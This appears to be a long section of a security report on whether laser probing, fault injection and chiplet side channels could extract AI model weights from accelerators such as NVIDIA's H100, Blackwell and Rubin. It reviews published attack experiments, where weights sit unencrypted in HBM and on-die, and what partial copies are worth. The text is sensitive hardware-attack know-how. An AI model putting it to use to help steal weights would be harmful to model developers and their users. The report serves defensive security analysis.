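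Two recently proposed sensor circuits detected that the clock had stopped, but the chip could no longer switch the transistors needed to erase the secret. The chip's own voltage alarm did not go off if the voltage dropped fast enough. Lohrke and colleagues recount that in 2013, researchers had already lowered the voltage of a smart-card chip until its clock stopped and still got a response from its memory, but they did not extract any data.

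The laser results in *Chypnosis* are modest. The team distinguished a 0 from a 1 in individual registers of a frozen chip, but the signal was weaker than at normal voltage and each scan took about 35 minutes. At that rate, scanning the 384 registers of a three-share AES key one by one would take more than nine days. The paper also reports recovering a byte of a masked AES key without the laser, by sending radio-frequency signals into the chip's power supply and measuring their reflection. The attack removes the need to control the clock, but the attacker still needs access to the supply voltage and a practice device.

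Ruhr University Bochum (2025), where some of the later co-authors work, reported that the team had also succeeded against FPGA versions of OpenTitan, an open design for security chips, and had bypassed the part that responds to attacks. The researchers notified AMD and Microchip and proposed a remedy. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* lists two product families as affected and twelve more products or families as under investigation. AMD recommended a clock monitor with a reset that works without a clock, but had not confirmed that this is effective. It went further here than in its bulletins on optical probing, perhaps because customers can build this remedy into chips they already own.

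### What the attacks had in common

The table compares the main experiments. The last column lists the most important things the researchers controlled or knew, besides having the chip.

| Experiment | Chip | Secret | Reported effort | Control or knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skorobogatov and Anderson, 2002 | Microcontroller | None; chosen bits changed | $30 flashgun | Own test program |
| Lohrke and colleagues, 2016 | 60 nm FPGA | 8-bit keys | 100,000 repeats for a waveform | Own design, clock and reset |
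| Tajik and colleagues, 2017 | 28 nm FPGA | Configuration data | Under 10 working days | Repeated starts |
| Lohrke and colleagues, 2018 | 20 nm FPGA | 256-bit key | 7 hours, then under 15 minutes per key | Battery supply, practice with chosen keys |
| Hériveaux, 2020 | Secure memory | Protected data slot | One fault | Commands sent to the chip |
| *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory*, 2021 | 60 nm FPGA | 128-bit key in 3 or 5 shares | 65 or 108 minutes | Clock, supply voltage, register positions |
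| Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021 | 20, 60 and 180 nm chips | 16 to 512 bits | About 20 to 178 hours of imaging | Hundreds of chosen keys |
| Mitard and colleagues, 2025 | 28 nm FPGA | Single register bits | About 35 minutes each | Supply voltage, practice device |

Researchers read only small secrets directly from where they were stored, at most 640 bits including the shares. This method takes more effort as the number of bits and the area they cover grow. The configuration files were much larger, but the chip repeatedly moved them past a few points where researchers could aim the laser. Whether a large secret is safe from probing therefore depends on whether the chip keeps moving the same data past the same place.

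The researchers always had the chip to themselves. They could keep it under a microscope for days, and several teams modified the circuit board or built a new one. None of them extracted a secret from a machine that someone else was using for normal work. Most targets were single dies, although Deric and colleagues have since probed a system with several dies.

Every successful reading also required the attacker to control the chip's restarts, clock or power supply. Later attacks relaxed some of these conditions, but usually took longer or got a poorer signal as a result.

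The papers give little information about how often an attack would succeed on the first attempt on a new chip. Most experimenters developed and tested their method on the same device, or on very few. First-attempt success matters less when every unit of a product contains the same key, because the attacker can ruin several units and needs to succeed only once. If a secret exists in only one machine, the attacker can still practise on other chips of the same model, but a mistake on the target chip could lose the secret permanently.

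## What stays unencrypted inside an accelerator package, and why?

Encrypted model weights become readable once the hardware decrypts them, as did the FPGA configuration files that researchers copied in 2017, and they then need some other protection. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and extended it in the later Blackwell and Rubin generations. Its documents show fairly clearly that the weights in an H100 server reach the GPU's package encrypted and are readable inside it.

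### From storage to the arithmetic units

The weights start out as an encrypted file. The AI service runs in a confidential virtual machine, a part of the server that the server's operating system can't read. Before this virtual machine receives any secrets, an attestation service checks signed evidence that the CPU and GPU are genuine and running the expected software. The GPU signs its part of the evidence with a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the owner can release the keys that decrypt the model only after this check.

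The CPU then decrypts the weights, which are readable inside its circuits. When they leave for the server's memory, an engine on the CPU die encrypts them with a key unique to that virtual machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) points out that the whole arrangement depends on this virtual machine, because it holds the privileges needed to configure the GPU. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in both AMD's and Intel's versions. An attacker with physical access to the server's memory can exploit some of them.

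The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory directly. The CPU therefore encrypts the weights again, with a session key that it agreed with the GPU at start-up, and puts them in a staging buffer, a stretch of ordinary memory that both can reach. The GPU fetches them over PCIe, the standard link between a server's processor and its add-on devices, and decrypts them on arrival. The cipher is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, which turns a message P into

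C = P ⊕ S(K, IV),

where S is a random-looking stream of bits produced from the session key K and a number IV that changes with every message. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, explains that without a changing IV, the same message would always look the same on the link and could give an eavesdropper clues. The changing IV also defeats integration, because the same weights produce different bits each time they cross. Inside the package there is no such variation, and a given weight has the same value every time the processor reads it.

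After decryption, the weights go into the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. On the H100, this memory is not encrypted. The weights stay unencrypted as they cross the interposer from HBM to the processor die and pass through its caches and registers to the arithmetic units.

NVIDIA guards the protected region with access rules. A firewall rejects attempts by the CPU or other GPUs to read it, the computing units cannot write protected data outside it, and the engines that copy data out must encrypt it first. Gu and colleagues tested part of the firewall by reading 4.2 million positions in the address window through which a server normally controls an H100. In normal mode, about 8% of the reads returned a value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 (0.02%) did, and almost all the others returned zero.

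Access rules like these work against software, which has to request data through the hardware, but they do nothing against laser probing, which observes the circuit directly. NVIDIA's marketing document *Confidential AI Solutions* promises protection for "GPU execution, memory, and register states". Registers have to hold readable values for the chip to compute with, so protecting them cannot simply mean encryption.

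The table follows the weights through an H100 server with confidential computing on.

| Place | State of the weights | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted | The owner withholds the key until the checks succeed |
| CPU | Readable | Isolation of the virtual machine |
| Server memory | Encrypted | Encryption engine on the CPU die |
| Staging buffer and PCIe link | Encrypted | Session key shared by CPU and GPU |
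| HBM | Readable | Access rules and the closed package |
| Interposer | Readable | The closed package |
| Caches, registers and arithmetic units | Readable | Access rules and the closed package |

The weights are also readable in the CPU, but they pass through it mainly when the service starts. They stay in the GPU's memory for as long as the service runs.

All this applies only if the operator turns on confidential computing and the CPU supports it. Aubrey's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* compares NVIDIA's own CPUs and lists the feature as unavailable on Grace, which NVIDIA pairs with Blackwell GPUs in its large racks, and as supported on Grace's successor, Vera. According to the same article, many of today's largest AI deployments run on Blackwell racks, so a good deal of frontier AI probably runs on machines without the full set of protections in the table.

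### What outsiders have been able to confirm

NVIDIA publishes overviews of its system but keeps most of the firmware and much of the software closed. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) tried to reconstruct the architecture and its threat model, and noted that official materials cover many technical details only briefly. Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, did the same in more depth with an H100. They modified the open parts of NVIDIA's software, observed the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, and combined their observations with information from NVIDIA's patents.

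They identified six routes by which data travel between the two. Where they could see the protection working, it encrypted message contents but often left some surrounding information readable, such as markers showing which command comes next. Transfer times also gave a clue to size, since 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. Someone in control of the server could use this to learn a little about what the GPU was doing, and might be able to repeat or drop commands, but would not obtain the weights. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA.

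The route that carries the weights was the hardest to check. It runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's partly closed-source software for programming GPUs. The team saw CUDA fetch the keys for the GPU's copying engines, which fits NVIDIA's description, but listed the route's secrecy and integrity as unknown. There is no sign that weights cross the link unencrypted, but the public evidence that they are encrypted is still mostly NVIDIA's own account.

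The two studies' evidence about the inside of the package comes from documents, patents and the behaviour of the software. Neither study opened a package, and their evidence does not show how hard it would be to observe data there.

### Links between GPUs

A large model runs on several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. Once the weights are loaded, most of this traffic is activations and partial results, so an unencrypted NVLink exposes users' data more than the developer's weights.

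In a 2023 white paper, Nertney named NVLink and PCIe as connections that a snooper might tap, and wrote that anything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted. When NVIDIA later released a confidential mode for servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. The white paper's successor, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), mentions only PCIe in its passage about snooping and states that NVLink traffic between Hopper GPUs is unencrypted.

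A customer asked on NVIDIA's developer forum whether a physical attacker could read this traffic. According to the reply, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, an attacker could, but it would be difficult in practice. NVLink is proprietary, so analysers for it are probably hard to get. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and the tap might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. The reply described the design as "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security", made to meet customer demand.

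Blackwell largely removed the need for this tradeoff. Its NVLink has dedicated circuits that encrypt and decrypt at close to full speed, according to another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* The feature took time to reach customers. Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted links among up to eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, but release notes from the same month listed confidential computing on Blackwell only for a single GPU (NVIDIA, 2025). A customer later reported on the forum that eight GPUs were working with full NVLink encryption. Aubrey describes a protected domain for Rubin that covers a whole rack of 72 GPUs, with encryption between GPUs, between CPU and GPU, and on PCIe.

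Over three generations, NVIDIA has extended encryption to more of the connections between packages. None of these documents announces encryption for the memory inside the packages.

### Which physical attacks NVIDIA covers

Nertney listed "basic physical attacks" among the threats that the H100's confidential mode addresses, and "sophisticated physical attacks" among those it does not. The stated goal for basic attacks is to prevent interposers on buses such as PCIe and server memory from leaking data or code. An interposer here is a tap inserted between two connectors, not the silicon interposer inside the package. Nertney and Mandakolathur repeated both lists unchanged for Hopper and Blackwell two years later.

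Gu and colleagues give opening the package to probe its internal connections or HBM as an example of an out-of-scope attack. Laser probing also begins by exposing the silicon, so it is out of scope too. If someone read data from an H100 with a laser, that would not contradict anything NVIDIA has promised. AMD has taken much the same position on optical attacks against its FPGAs.

Whether Blackwell and Rubin encrypt their memory is less certain. The 2025 white paper doesn't mention HBM. Its reference to keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories" doesn't settle the question, because the 2023 paper used nearly the same words about the H100, whose HBM is unencrypted. NVIDIA's performance tests on Blackwell are a better clue. NVIDIA attributes the slowdown from confidential computing to the extra work of launching each task securely and to slower transfers from the CPU.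 If the chip also encrypted its HBM and this slowed it noticeably, memory should have been on that list. For Rubin, Aubrey describes a "fully encrypted" environment, but the technologies listed under that heading protect links between devices and don't include HBM4, Rubin's memory. The most likely reading is that all three generations keep weights readable in HBM, though NVIDIA has only made this explicit for the H100.

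### Other accelerators

NVIDIA's competitors are harder to assess. VentureBeat contrasted NVIDIA's approach of building confidential computing into every component with that of AMD, whose Helios rack holds 31 terabytes of HBM4 and prioritizes open standards for the links between accelerators. Those standards do not determine whether the HBM is encrypted. It is also unclear from public documents whether Google's TPUs or AWS's Trainium chips encrypt data in HBM, so there is no good basis for ranking them against NVIDIA.

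Research designs exist for other kinds of AI processor too, and Gu and colleagues note that their designers generally have more freedom to change the hardware than those working with finished GPUs. Huawei researchers have proposed Ascend-CC for the company's Ascend processors. It encrypts both the user's data and the model's parameters so that nobody has to trust the host server. That aim is close to NVIDIA's, and a design can meet it while leaving memory inside the package unencrypted, so Ascend-CC is not evidence of protection against laser attacks.

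### What encrypting the memory would cost

A GPU's arithmetic units need plaintext, but its memory could in principle stay encrypted. Gu and colleagues write that code and data must ultimately be in plaintext in the GPU's memory for the GPU to process them. However, CPUs with confidential computing already keep their memory encrypted and decrypt data as it enters the processor die. Leaving HBM unencrypted is therefore a design choice, since a GPU could in principle do the same.

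Designers leave memory inside the package unencrypted mostly for speed. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018), which presented an early design for confidential computing on GPUs from Microsoft Research and the University of Lisbon, argued that protecting the memory with encryption and a Merkle tree would take up a significant share of its capacity and bandwidth, both already scarce. A Merkle tree is a hierarchy of short fingerprints that lets the chip detect tampering with its data. The fingerprints take up space, and checking them requires extra reads.

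This argument combines two kinds of protection that can be used separately: encryption, which keeps data secret, and the tree, which guards against tampering. Stealing weights only requires reading them, and encryption alone would obstruct that with little or no loss of capacity. Volos and colleagues also did not measure the overhead of memory encryption. The 17 to 33% slowdown they reported for their system came mainly from encrypting traffic to and from the GPU, and they obtained it by emulating the new hardware on existing NVIDIA cards.

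Still, bandwidth is a real problem, and it matters much more for HBM than for the link between the CPU and the GPU. On early H100 systems, the CPU could encrypt about 4 gigabytes a second for transfer to the GPU. Filling an 80-gigabyte GPU with weights at that speed takes 20 seconds, which hardly matters if the service then runs for days. But the processor reads the weights from HBM repeatedly while it generates text, so any slowdown there would affect every word it generates.

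Rubin gives an idea of the scale. Its memory delivers up to 22 terabytes a second, about six times the 3.6 terabytes a second of its NVLink connection. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so keeping up with the memory would take

22 × 10¹² / 16 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹²

block operations a second. If one circuit could complete a block on every tick of a 2-gigahertz clock, the chip would need nearly 700 of them running in parallel. They would take up area and draw power in a package that is already difficult to cool, and decryption would add a short delay to each read. On a processor as large as Rubin this is not obviously prohibitive, and NVLink encryption also looked too expensive until Blackwell gave it dedicated circuits. Researchers have proposed ways to encrypt accelerator memory at a lower cost.

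Leaving HBM unencrypted helps NVIDIA present confidential computing as having little effect on performance. When NVIDIA ran a model with 397 billion parameters on Blackwell Ultra GPUs, turning the feature on reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the input. Customers comparing products would quickly notice a larger slowdown, but they can't easily see the benefit of protection against an attack that nobody has publicly carried out on such a chip.

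The H100's development history may also help explain why its HBM is unencrypted. NVIDIA already had a feature that kept decrypted films in an isolated area of GPU memory so that software couldn't copy them, and its engineers built confidential computing from there. They asked for the necessary hardware features late in the H100's development. Encrypting all traffic to HBM would have required changes to one of the most performance-critical parts of the chip.

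### The package as a wall

Designers would be more willing to accept the overhead of encrypting HBM if they thought outsiders could easily read it. Volos and colleagues gave the clearest early statement of why designers thought otherwise. They assumed an attacker who controls all the software on the server and has physical access to the hardware, including the buses to the CPU's memory and to the GPU. But they placed the GPU's package, including its memory, inside the trust boundary, within which a design assumes that no attacker can observe data.

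Volos and colleagues based this assumption on how memory connects to the processor. A CPU's memory usually sits in separate modules, connected by copper tracks on the circuit board that are easy to tap. A data-centre GPU's memory connects to the GPU through wiring in the interposer, which is sealed inside the package. The researchers judged it "extremely hard for an attacker to open a GPU package and snoop" on this wiring. The assumption also kept their design simple, because they did not have to change the GPU's cores or memory controller.

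NVIDIA's engineers reasoned similarly about the H100. They left its HBM unencrypted because they considered memory inside the package secure against common physical attack tools, such as taps on a connector. Gu and colleagues add that modern packages have dense connections and protective layers, which make probing difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

This argument is convincing against taps and needles. A standard bus analyser plugs into a standard connector, and there is none between a GPU and its HBM. But none of these works reports an attempt to get inside the package, so the difficulty is still an expert judgement. The risk of destroying the chip is also a weaker deterrent than it seems, because an AI company normally loads the same weights into many machines.

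The reasoning also supports only part of the assumption. Volos and colleagues explained why the wiring between the GPU and its memory is hard to tap, but they trusted the entire package, including the processor dies, where the weights are unencrypted in any case. They acknowledged that a dishonest assembler could hide an extra die between the processor and the memory, but left that attack outside the scope of their work. Laser probing needs no contact with the wiring, and Deric and colleagues later tested whether an attacker could use it to read signals passing between dies.

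## Are signals that pass between dies easier to read?

A laser can read signals that pass between dies without being attached to the wiring. Designers trusted the wiring inside an accelerator package largely because an attacker would struggle to attach anything to it. Every signal that crosses the interposer starts at a driver, a group of transistors in the sending die that pushes the voltage on the wire up or down. In a flip-chip package, these transistors lie beneath the bare back of the die, so a laser aimed at the driver can pick up the same bits without having to reach the interposer.

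In 2024, Deric and colleagues carried out what they describe as the first laser probing attack on chiplets. On the one chip they tested, signals leaving a die were clearly easier to read than signals that stayed inside it. The signals were the team's own test patterns, so the experiment is better evidence of how exposed such links are than of what a thief could take from them.

### Why the drivers stand out

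The target was an AMD FPGA with three identical dies, made in a 16 nm process and mounted side by side on a 65 nm interposer. Neighbouring dies are joined by 17,280 wires. Each wire is only a few millimetres long, but that is a great distance compared with the local wiring inside a die, and the signal also has to pass through microbumps, the tiny metal connections between die and interposer. The wire and bumps together have a large capacitance, which means that the driver has to move a lot of charge to change their voltage. A driver that supplies a current I changes the voltage on a capacitance C by an amount V in a time of roughly

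t ≈ CV / I.

If a wire has ten times the capacitance and has to switch just as fast, its driver must supply ten times the current, so designers make the driver's transistors larger. A larger transistor has more mobile charge under the laser beam, so the reflected light changes more when it switches. It also fills more of the laser spot, so its neighbours contribute less to the reflected signal.

This advantage should shrink more slowly than ordinary transistors do, because a driver has to charge its bumps and wire regardless of the process used to make the die. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* describes how difficult it is to see individual gates at 7 nm and below, and this difficulty therefore applies less to drivers between dies. However, chip makers also want these links to use little power. According to Deric and colleagues, the interfaces from Intel, TSMC and AMD already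 use less than a picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per bit, and nobody has published a measurement of how visible the drivers are on a current AI accelerator.

Links between dies are also easier to find and harder to hide. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* lists finding the right signal as the second main obstacle to optical probing, besides resolution. An engineer diagnosing a fault has test patterns that show where to look, but an attacker may face a design that deliberately hides the secret. Deric and colleagues add that designers tend to divide a system by function, so the wires between dies are likely to carry important data.

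Bhatnagar, Mota and Neustadter (2025) take a similar view in *Why Electrical Design Matters in Chiplet Architectures*, which describes links between dies as "easier to identify and probe" than paths on a single die. They work for Cadence and Synopsys, which sell chip-design tools, and wrote for the consortium behind UCIe, an open standard for connecting chiplets.

### What the laser picked up

The team loaded a test design that made 24 drivers and 32 ordinary registers switch 100 million times a second, and took a frequency map of both. The drivers looked much larger than the registers, and each spot among the registers was two registers blurred together. The team worked out which spot belonged to which wire by switching the drivers on one at a time.

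The team took a couple of hours to find the points of interest on an unfamiliar chip. After that, they could recognise groups of drivers by eye within minutes, without another frequency map. Ordinary logic was too small to recognise this way.

The researchers then used waveform probing to read the bits on individual wires, comparing a driver with an ordinary register. As noted earlier, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 11.2 to 34.1 for the driver and from 9.5 to 12.3 for the register between 5 and 100 integrations. The paper gives no unit, so these figures could be plain ratios or decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 10 means ten times the power and 20 a hundred times. Plain ratios are more likely, because the driver's figure rose by 22.9, while averaging twenty times as many repeats can improve the ratio by only about 13 decibels (10 log₁₀ 20) if the noise is random.

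On that reading, the driver's signal was only 17% better than the register's after 5 integrations but 2.8 times as good after 100. The driver's signal after 5 integrations was also nearly as clear as the register's after 100, so an attacker could get a similar signal from the driver with about a twentieth of the repeats. This difference hardly matters for a test signal that repeats millions of times a second, but it would matter a good deal if every repeat required restarting the chip.

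The comparison uses only one published waveform of each kind, with no range given, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. The register could also be read. The main difference was that finding the right point in ordinary logic took longer scans at higher resolution. *Evaluation of Defense and Attack Strategies for Chiplet-Based Systems*, a 2025 dissertation that includes the experiment, concludes that probing the links takes "significantly less effort" than probing points inside a die.

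### Could the chip notice the laser?

A needle placed on a wire adds capacitance, which slows the signal. The dissertation found that the delays of interposer wires form a reliable fingerprint of a package, and that a chip can detect physical tampering from changes in this fingerprint. A laser of the wavelength used here adds no capacitance, but it warms the driver and so slows it slightly. The team therefore tested whether the same kind of sensor would detect the laser.

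The team compared the probed wire's delay with that of a distant control wire, so that chip-wide temperature changes would largely cancel out. The sending die transmitted a known pattern while the sensor shifted the sending and receiving clocks relative to each other in steps of 14.3 picoseconds. The team defined the wire's delay as the shift at which the receiver read a rising signal correctly half the time. Such a sensor can detect changes much smaller than one step by repeating the measurement many times.

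At full power, the laser slowed the probed wire by 0.792 picoseconds. The probed wire was 39.090 picoseconds faster than the control wire with the laser off, and 38.298 picoseconds faster with the laser at full power.

In a longer version of the paper, Deric and colleagues also tested a sensor that sends the signal down a chain of 240 delay elements and counts how many it passes before the clock ticks. The count fell by an average of 0.413 elements. If the first sensor's measurement was right, each element delays the signal by about 1.9 picoseconds, reasonably close to AMD's cautious estimate of 2.75. The two results therefore support each other, and the slowdown is very probably real.

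But a chip would have trouble distinguishing the laser's effect from ordinary warming. The delay increased gradually over about a second, as it might if nearby circuits became busier. Individual measurements with the laser on and off overlapped heavily, so the difference showed up only in averages. The researchers also knew when the laser was on, and a chip in normal use would not have that information. The first sensor had a further limitation: the wire could not carry normal data during a measurement because it had to carry the known pattern. Deric and colleagues concluded that reliable detection remains an open problem.

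Their result concerns delay sensors on wires between dies, and doesn't mean that laser probing is undetectable in general. *LaserEscape* (2024), which shares two authors with their paper, reported reliable detection on a single 28 nm chip. Alioto, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Laser Voltage Probing Attack Detection via Leakage Shift Monitoring Without Dedicated Sensors*, built detection into a 28 nm test chip with 4.35% more area. In their measurements, attacks differed from normal operation by well over six standard deviations, a gap that random noise would almost never produce. It is still unknown how well either method would work on a large package with several dies.

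### From a test pattern to a real secret

The threat model in the 2024 study is an attacker who owns the chip, rents the microscope and wants to extract secret data such as a decryption key. The experiment covered only part of such an attack. The researchers designed the signal themselves, so they knew what the waveform should look like, and they had a timing reference for lining up the repeats. They did not extract a key, and they did not practise on one chip and then attack another.

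Deric and colleagues could also load circuits onto the FPGA just to help them locate things on the chip. The buyer of an AI accelerator can choose what software it runs but cannot change its circuits. The researchers argue that the steps for a chip with fixed circuits would be analogous. That may be true, but they did not test it, and finding the right place was a large part of the work even with an FPGA.

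As in other waveform probing, the attacker would also have to make the chip replay the data. The paper therefore proposes masking the signals with fresh random bits.

Heat was a problem even in this favourable setting. Without its heat sink, the FPGA idled at 65 to 75 °C, almost 40 degrees hotter than normal. The team moved much of the data collection to a second circuit board to keep the FPGA from overheating. An accelerator serving a large model produces far more heat than an FPGA running a small test pattern.

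Deric and colleagues did not probe a GPU, HBM or any model data. Their FPGA's three dies lie side by side, so the back of each is accessible once the lid is off. HBM dies are stacked, so only the top one exposes its back. Data leave the stack through the bottom die, beneath all the others and their metal layers. The drivers that send weights to the processor are therefore much better hidden than the drivers read on the FPGA. There is no public optical measurement of the link between a processor and its HBM.

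The study still weakens Volos and colleagues' assumption that attackers cannot reach wiring inside a package. The 2024 experiment shows that, once the package is open, an attacker can read a signal crossing the interposer between side-by-side dies without touching the wire. Designers who want to rely on the package to protect such links now need a different argument, for example that nobody could open it unnoticed or keep it running afterwards. HBM's stacked construction may well be a serious obstacle, but nobody has tested that publicly either.

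No later public study appears to have repeated the measurement or extended it to another multi-die package. Optical work on AMD's FPGAs has continued, but the weakness AMD disclosed in February 2026 involved configuration data on an internal bus, not the links between dies.

### When one die observes another

An attacker might not need a laser if they could use one die in the package to observe another. Dies in a package sit close together and often share power wiring, so activity in one can disturb another even when no data pass between them.

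In *ChipletQuake*, Monfared, Safa and Tajik (2025) used this effect for defence. They used one die of a multi-die FPGA to check the hardware around it. The die held 32 small blocks, each with a circuit that draws current at a chosen frequency and a sensor that measures the resulting ripple in the supply voltage. The size of the ripple depends on the impedance of the shared power network (its opposition to a changing current). Adding or altering a circuit on a neighbouring die changes the impedance slightly, even if that circuit is idle, and so does tampering with the interposer. The checking die compares its readings with earlier ones from a system known to be sound.

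The method needs no signal connection to the neighbouring die, and the team reported that it detected hidden malicious circuits and changes to the interposer. It checks the hardware but does not read the data the neighbour is processing. Deric and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which two dies passed messages through their shared power supply, but the attacker had to control the circuits at both ends.

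In *Spying Across Chiplets*, Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues (2026) studied whether an attacker could use an antenna or similar part, built into one die for legitimate communication, to pick up secrets from the die next to it. Their target was a small simulated circuit in a 130 nm process that combined an 8-bit input *x* with an 8-bit secret key *k* and looked up the result in S, a fixed substitution table from the AES cipher.

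The attack relies on the fact that a circuit's current depends on how many bits are 1. The attacker knows the inputs and tries all 256 possible keys. For each guess *k*\*, the attacker predicts the number of 1s in

S(x ⊕ k\*)

for every input and checks how well the predictions match the recorded current. The correct guess should match best. When the researchers applied this to the victim's own supply current, using one recording for each of the 256 possible inputs, the key stood out clearly.

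They then fed the recorded currents into an electromagnetic simulation with a second die 20 µm away. In one version, a small metal plate on the second die picked up the signal. The plate responded to changes in the current rather than the current itself, so the team summed successive samples to roughly recover the original shape, and the key was visible again. In the other version, a 1 mm metal line picked up a more complicated mixture, and the key was visible only at the very end of the recording, when the table's output changed.

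This is much weaker evidence than the laser experiment, because the attack was only simulated. The victim was a single small circuit with no other activity around it. The model simplified the power wiring and left out the capacitors that steady the supply in real chips and would reduce the leak. Di Natale and colleagues say the results prove only that some leakage is possible, and they advise caution about its strength and quality.

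The attacker also needs control of a die that can receive the signal and convert it into digital form. A supplier could deliver a malicious die, or someone could misuse a legitimate one through its firmware. The accelerators described earlier connect their dies by wire, although researchers have explored radio links for future AI chips.

Unlike a laser, a hostile die would already be inside the sealed package, so it could help a thief while the machine was in normal service, with the lid and cooler in place. The difficulty is getting it there. Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *2.5D Root of Trust*, note that one company designs nearly all the chiplets in today's interposer-based systems and a second company manufactures them. They expect packages to combine parts from many suppliers in the near future, some of whom may be untrustworthy, which would give an attacker more opportunities.

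Even then, an attacker with a hostile die might do better to exploit the package's shared communication network than to pick up stray signals. Williams and colleagues describe how a malicious chiplet on that network could snoop on messages meant for other dies, or abuse the system that keeps their copies of data consistent to reach memory it has no permission to read. The chiplet would receive the data in digital form, so the attacker would not have to reconstruct them from faint changes in a neighbouring die's current.

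## Do results on keys carry over to model weights?

Researchers have used lasers to read secrets directly from where a chip stores them, but those secrets came to 640 bits at most. A model with 100 billion weights of 8 bits each, which is well below the size of the largest models, contains

100 × 10⁹ × 8 = 8 × 10¹¹ bits,

or about 3 billion times as much as a 256-bit key. Weights carry a little less information than their storage size suggests, but this hardly narrows the gap. In the first layer of a small language model, *Kraken* counted only 5,106 values that a 16-bit weight could take, which amounts to about 12.3 bits (log₂ 5,106). That would save a thief about a quarter of the reading.

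In 2017, researchers copied FPGA configuration files, which are much larger than keys, by probing a narrow connection that carried them. But the 100-billion-weight model is about 33,000 times larger than one of those files, and accelerators move weights through very wide connections. Rubin's memory needs thousands of parallel wires to reach its full speed, so each wire carries only a tiny share of the weights. Averaging is also harder because an accelerator works through billions of other weights before it returns to the same one, while a chip that reuses a short key repeats the same few bits each time.

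A thief can also check a key by trying to decrypt something with it. A single weight has no such test, because a small change to one weight usually leaves the model's answers almost the same. For the same reason, a copy with errors may still be useful.

### What an incomplete copy is worth

A thief can use a partly recovered key only if few enough bits are missing for a computer to try every possibility. If the thief knows which *u* bits are missing, there are at most 2ᵘ possibilities. With 230 of 256 bits known, that is 2²⁶, or about 67 million, which an ordinary computer can easily try. With only 154 bits known (60%), there are about 5 × 10³⁰, far too many for any computer.

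A model loses quality more gradually, partly because some bits of a weight matter much more than others. In the usual signed format, an 8-bit weight has the value

w = −128b₀ + 64b₁ + 32b₂ + 16b₃ + 8b₄ + 4b₅ + 2b₆ + b₇,

so the top bit, b₀, decides the sign, while the last bit barely matters. Someone who learns that the first two bits are 0 knows that the weight lies between 0 and 63.

In *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models*, Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) measured how much such partial knowledge helps a thief. They simulated the theft of two image classifiers with roughly 100,000 weights each, one that sorts small colour photographs into ten categories and one that recognises handwritten digits. They then trained replacements on 8% of the original training data, keeping each weight within the range that the recovered bits allowed.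 The simulated thief also had any lower bits the attack happened to find. The table shows how accurate the replacements were.

| Share of top bits recovered | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 75.3% | 92.9% |
| At least 80% | 69.4% | 92.1% |
| At least 70% | 54.6% | 90.5% |
| At least 60% | 40.6% | 64.5% |
| Original model | 79.4% | 94.9% |

With 90% of the top bits, the copy was nearly as good as the original, but much of that was due to the extra training. When the team skipped the training and filled the missing bits at random, accuracy was only 26.0% on photographs and 75.8% on digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

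An attacker can use even a poor copy to design inputs that fool the original model. Inputs designed on the best copy of the photograph classifier cut the original's accuracy to 1.8%, and those designed on the worst copy still cut it to 34.8%.

Hector and colleagues did not test this kind of repair on a large language model, so it is uncertain how well it would work on one. Eight per cent of a frontier model's training text would be an enormous collection, and training on it would cost much of what the thief hoped to save. A state attacker could probably gather the text and buy the computing power, so a damaged copy might still be worth having, but the results on small classifiers don't show how much it would be worth.

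### Models spread over several packages

A thief who reads one accelerator gets at most the weights it holds. At one byte per weight, the 100-billion-weight model takes up 100 gigabytes, so it needs at least two 80-gigabyte H100s. Operators can give each accelerator some complete layers, or split the grids of numbers in every layer into strips and give each accelerator one strip of every grid. In both cases, the weights on one accelerator aren't enough to run the model.

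Missing layers are also harder to replace than missing bits. The retraining in the simulations worked because the thief knew something about most of the weights. A thief with only a quarter of a model's layers knows nothing about the weights in the others and would have to train them almost from scratch. Models adapted from openly available ones are an exception, because the thief can get most of their weights legally.

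Operators split models to fit them into memory and to run them faster, not for security, so this limit can disappear when the hardware improves. A single Rubin package has 288 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the entire 100-billion-weight model.

### Laser faults on neural networks

The laser experiments on neural networks used fault injection, mostly to make the network give wrong answers. *DeepLaser* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2018) targeted an 8-bit microcontroller, a small, cheap processor of the kind found in household devices. It ran a network with randomly chosen weights. The network had 19 inputs, 12 neurons in the middle layer and 10 outputs, which makes 348 weights if each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer.

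The team used the laser to make the chip skip one instruction while it calculated an activation function, the step that turns a neuron's sum into its output. One such function is the sigmoid,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If the chip skips the instruction that changes the sign of *x*, the result is 1 / (1 + eˣ), which equals 1 − σ(x). A neuron that should output 0.9 then outputs 0.1. With ReLU, a simpler function that many modern networks use, the fault set the output to zero.

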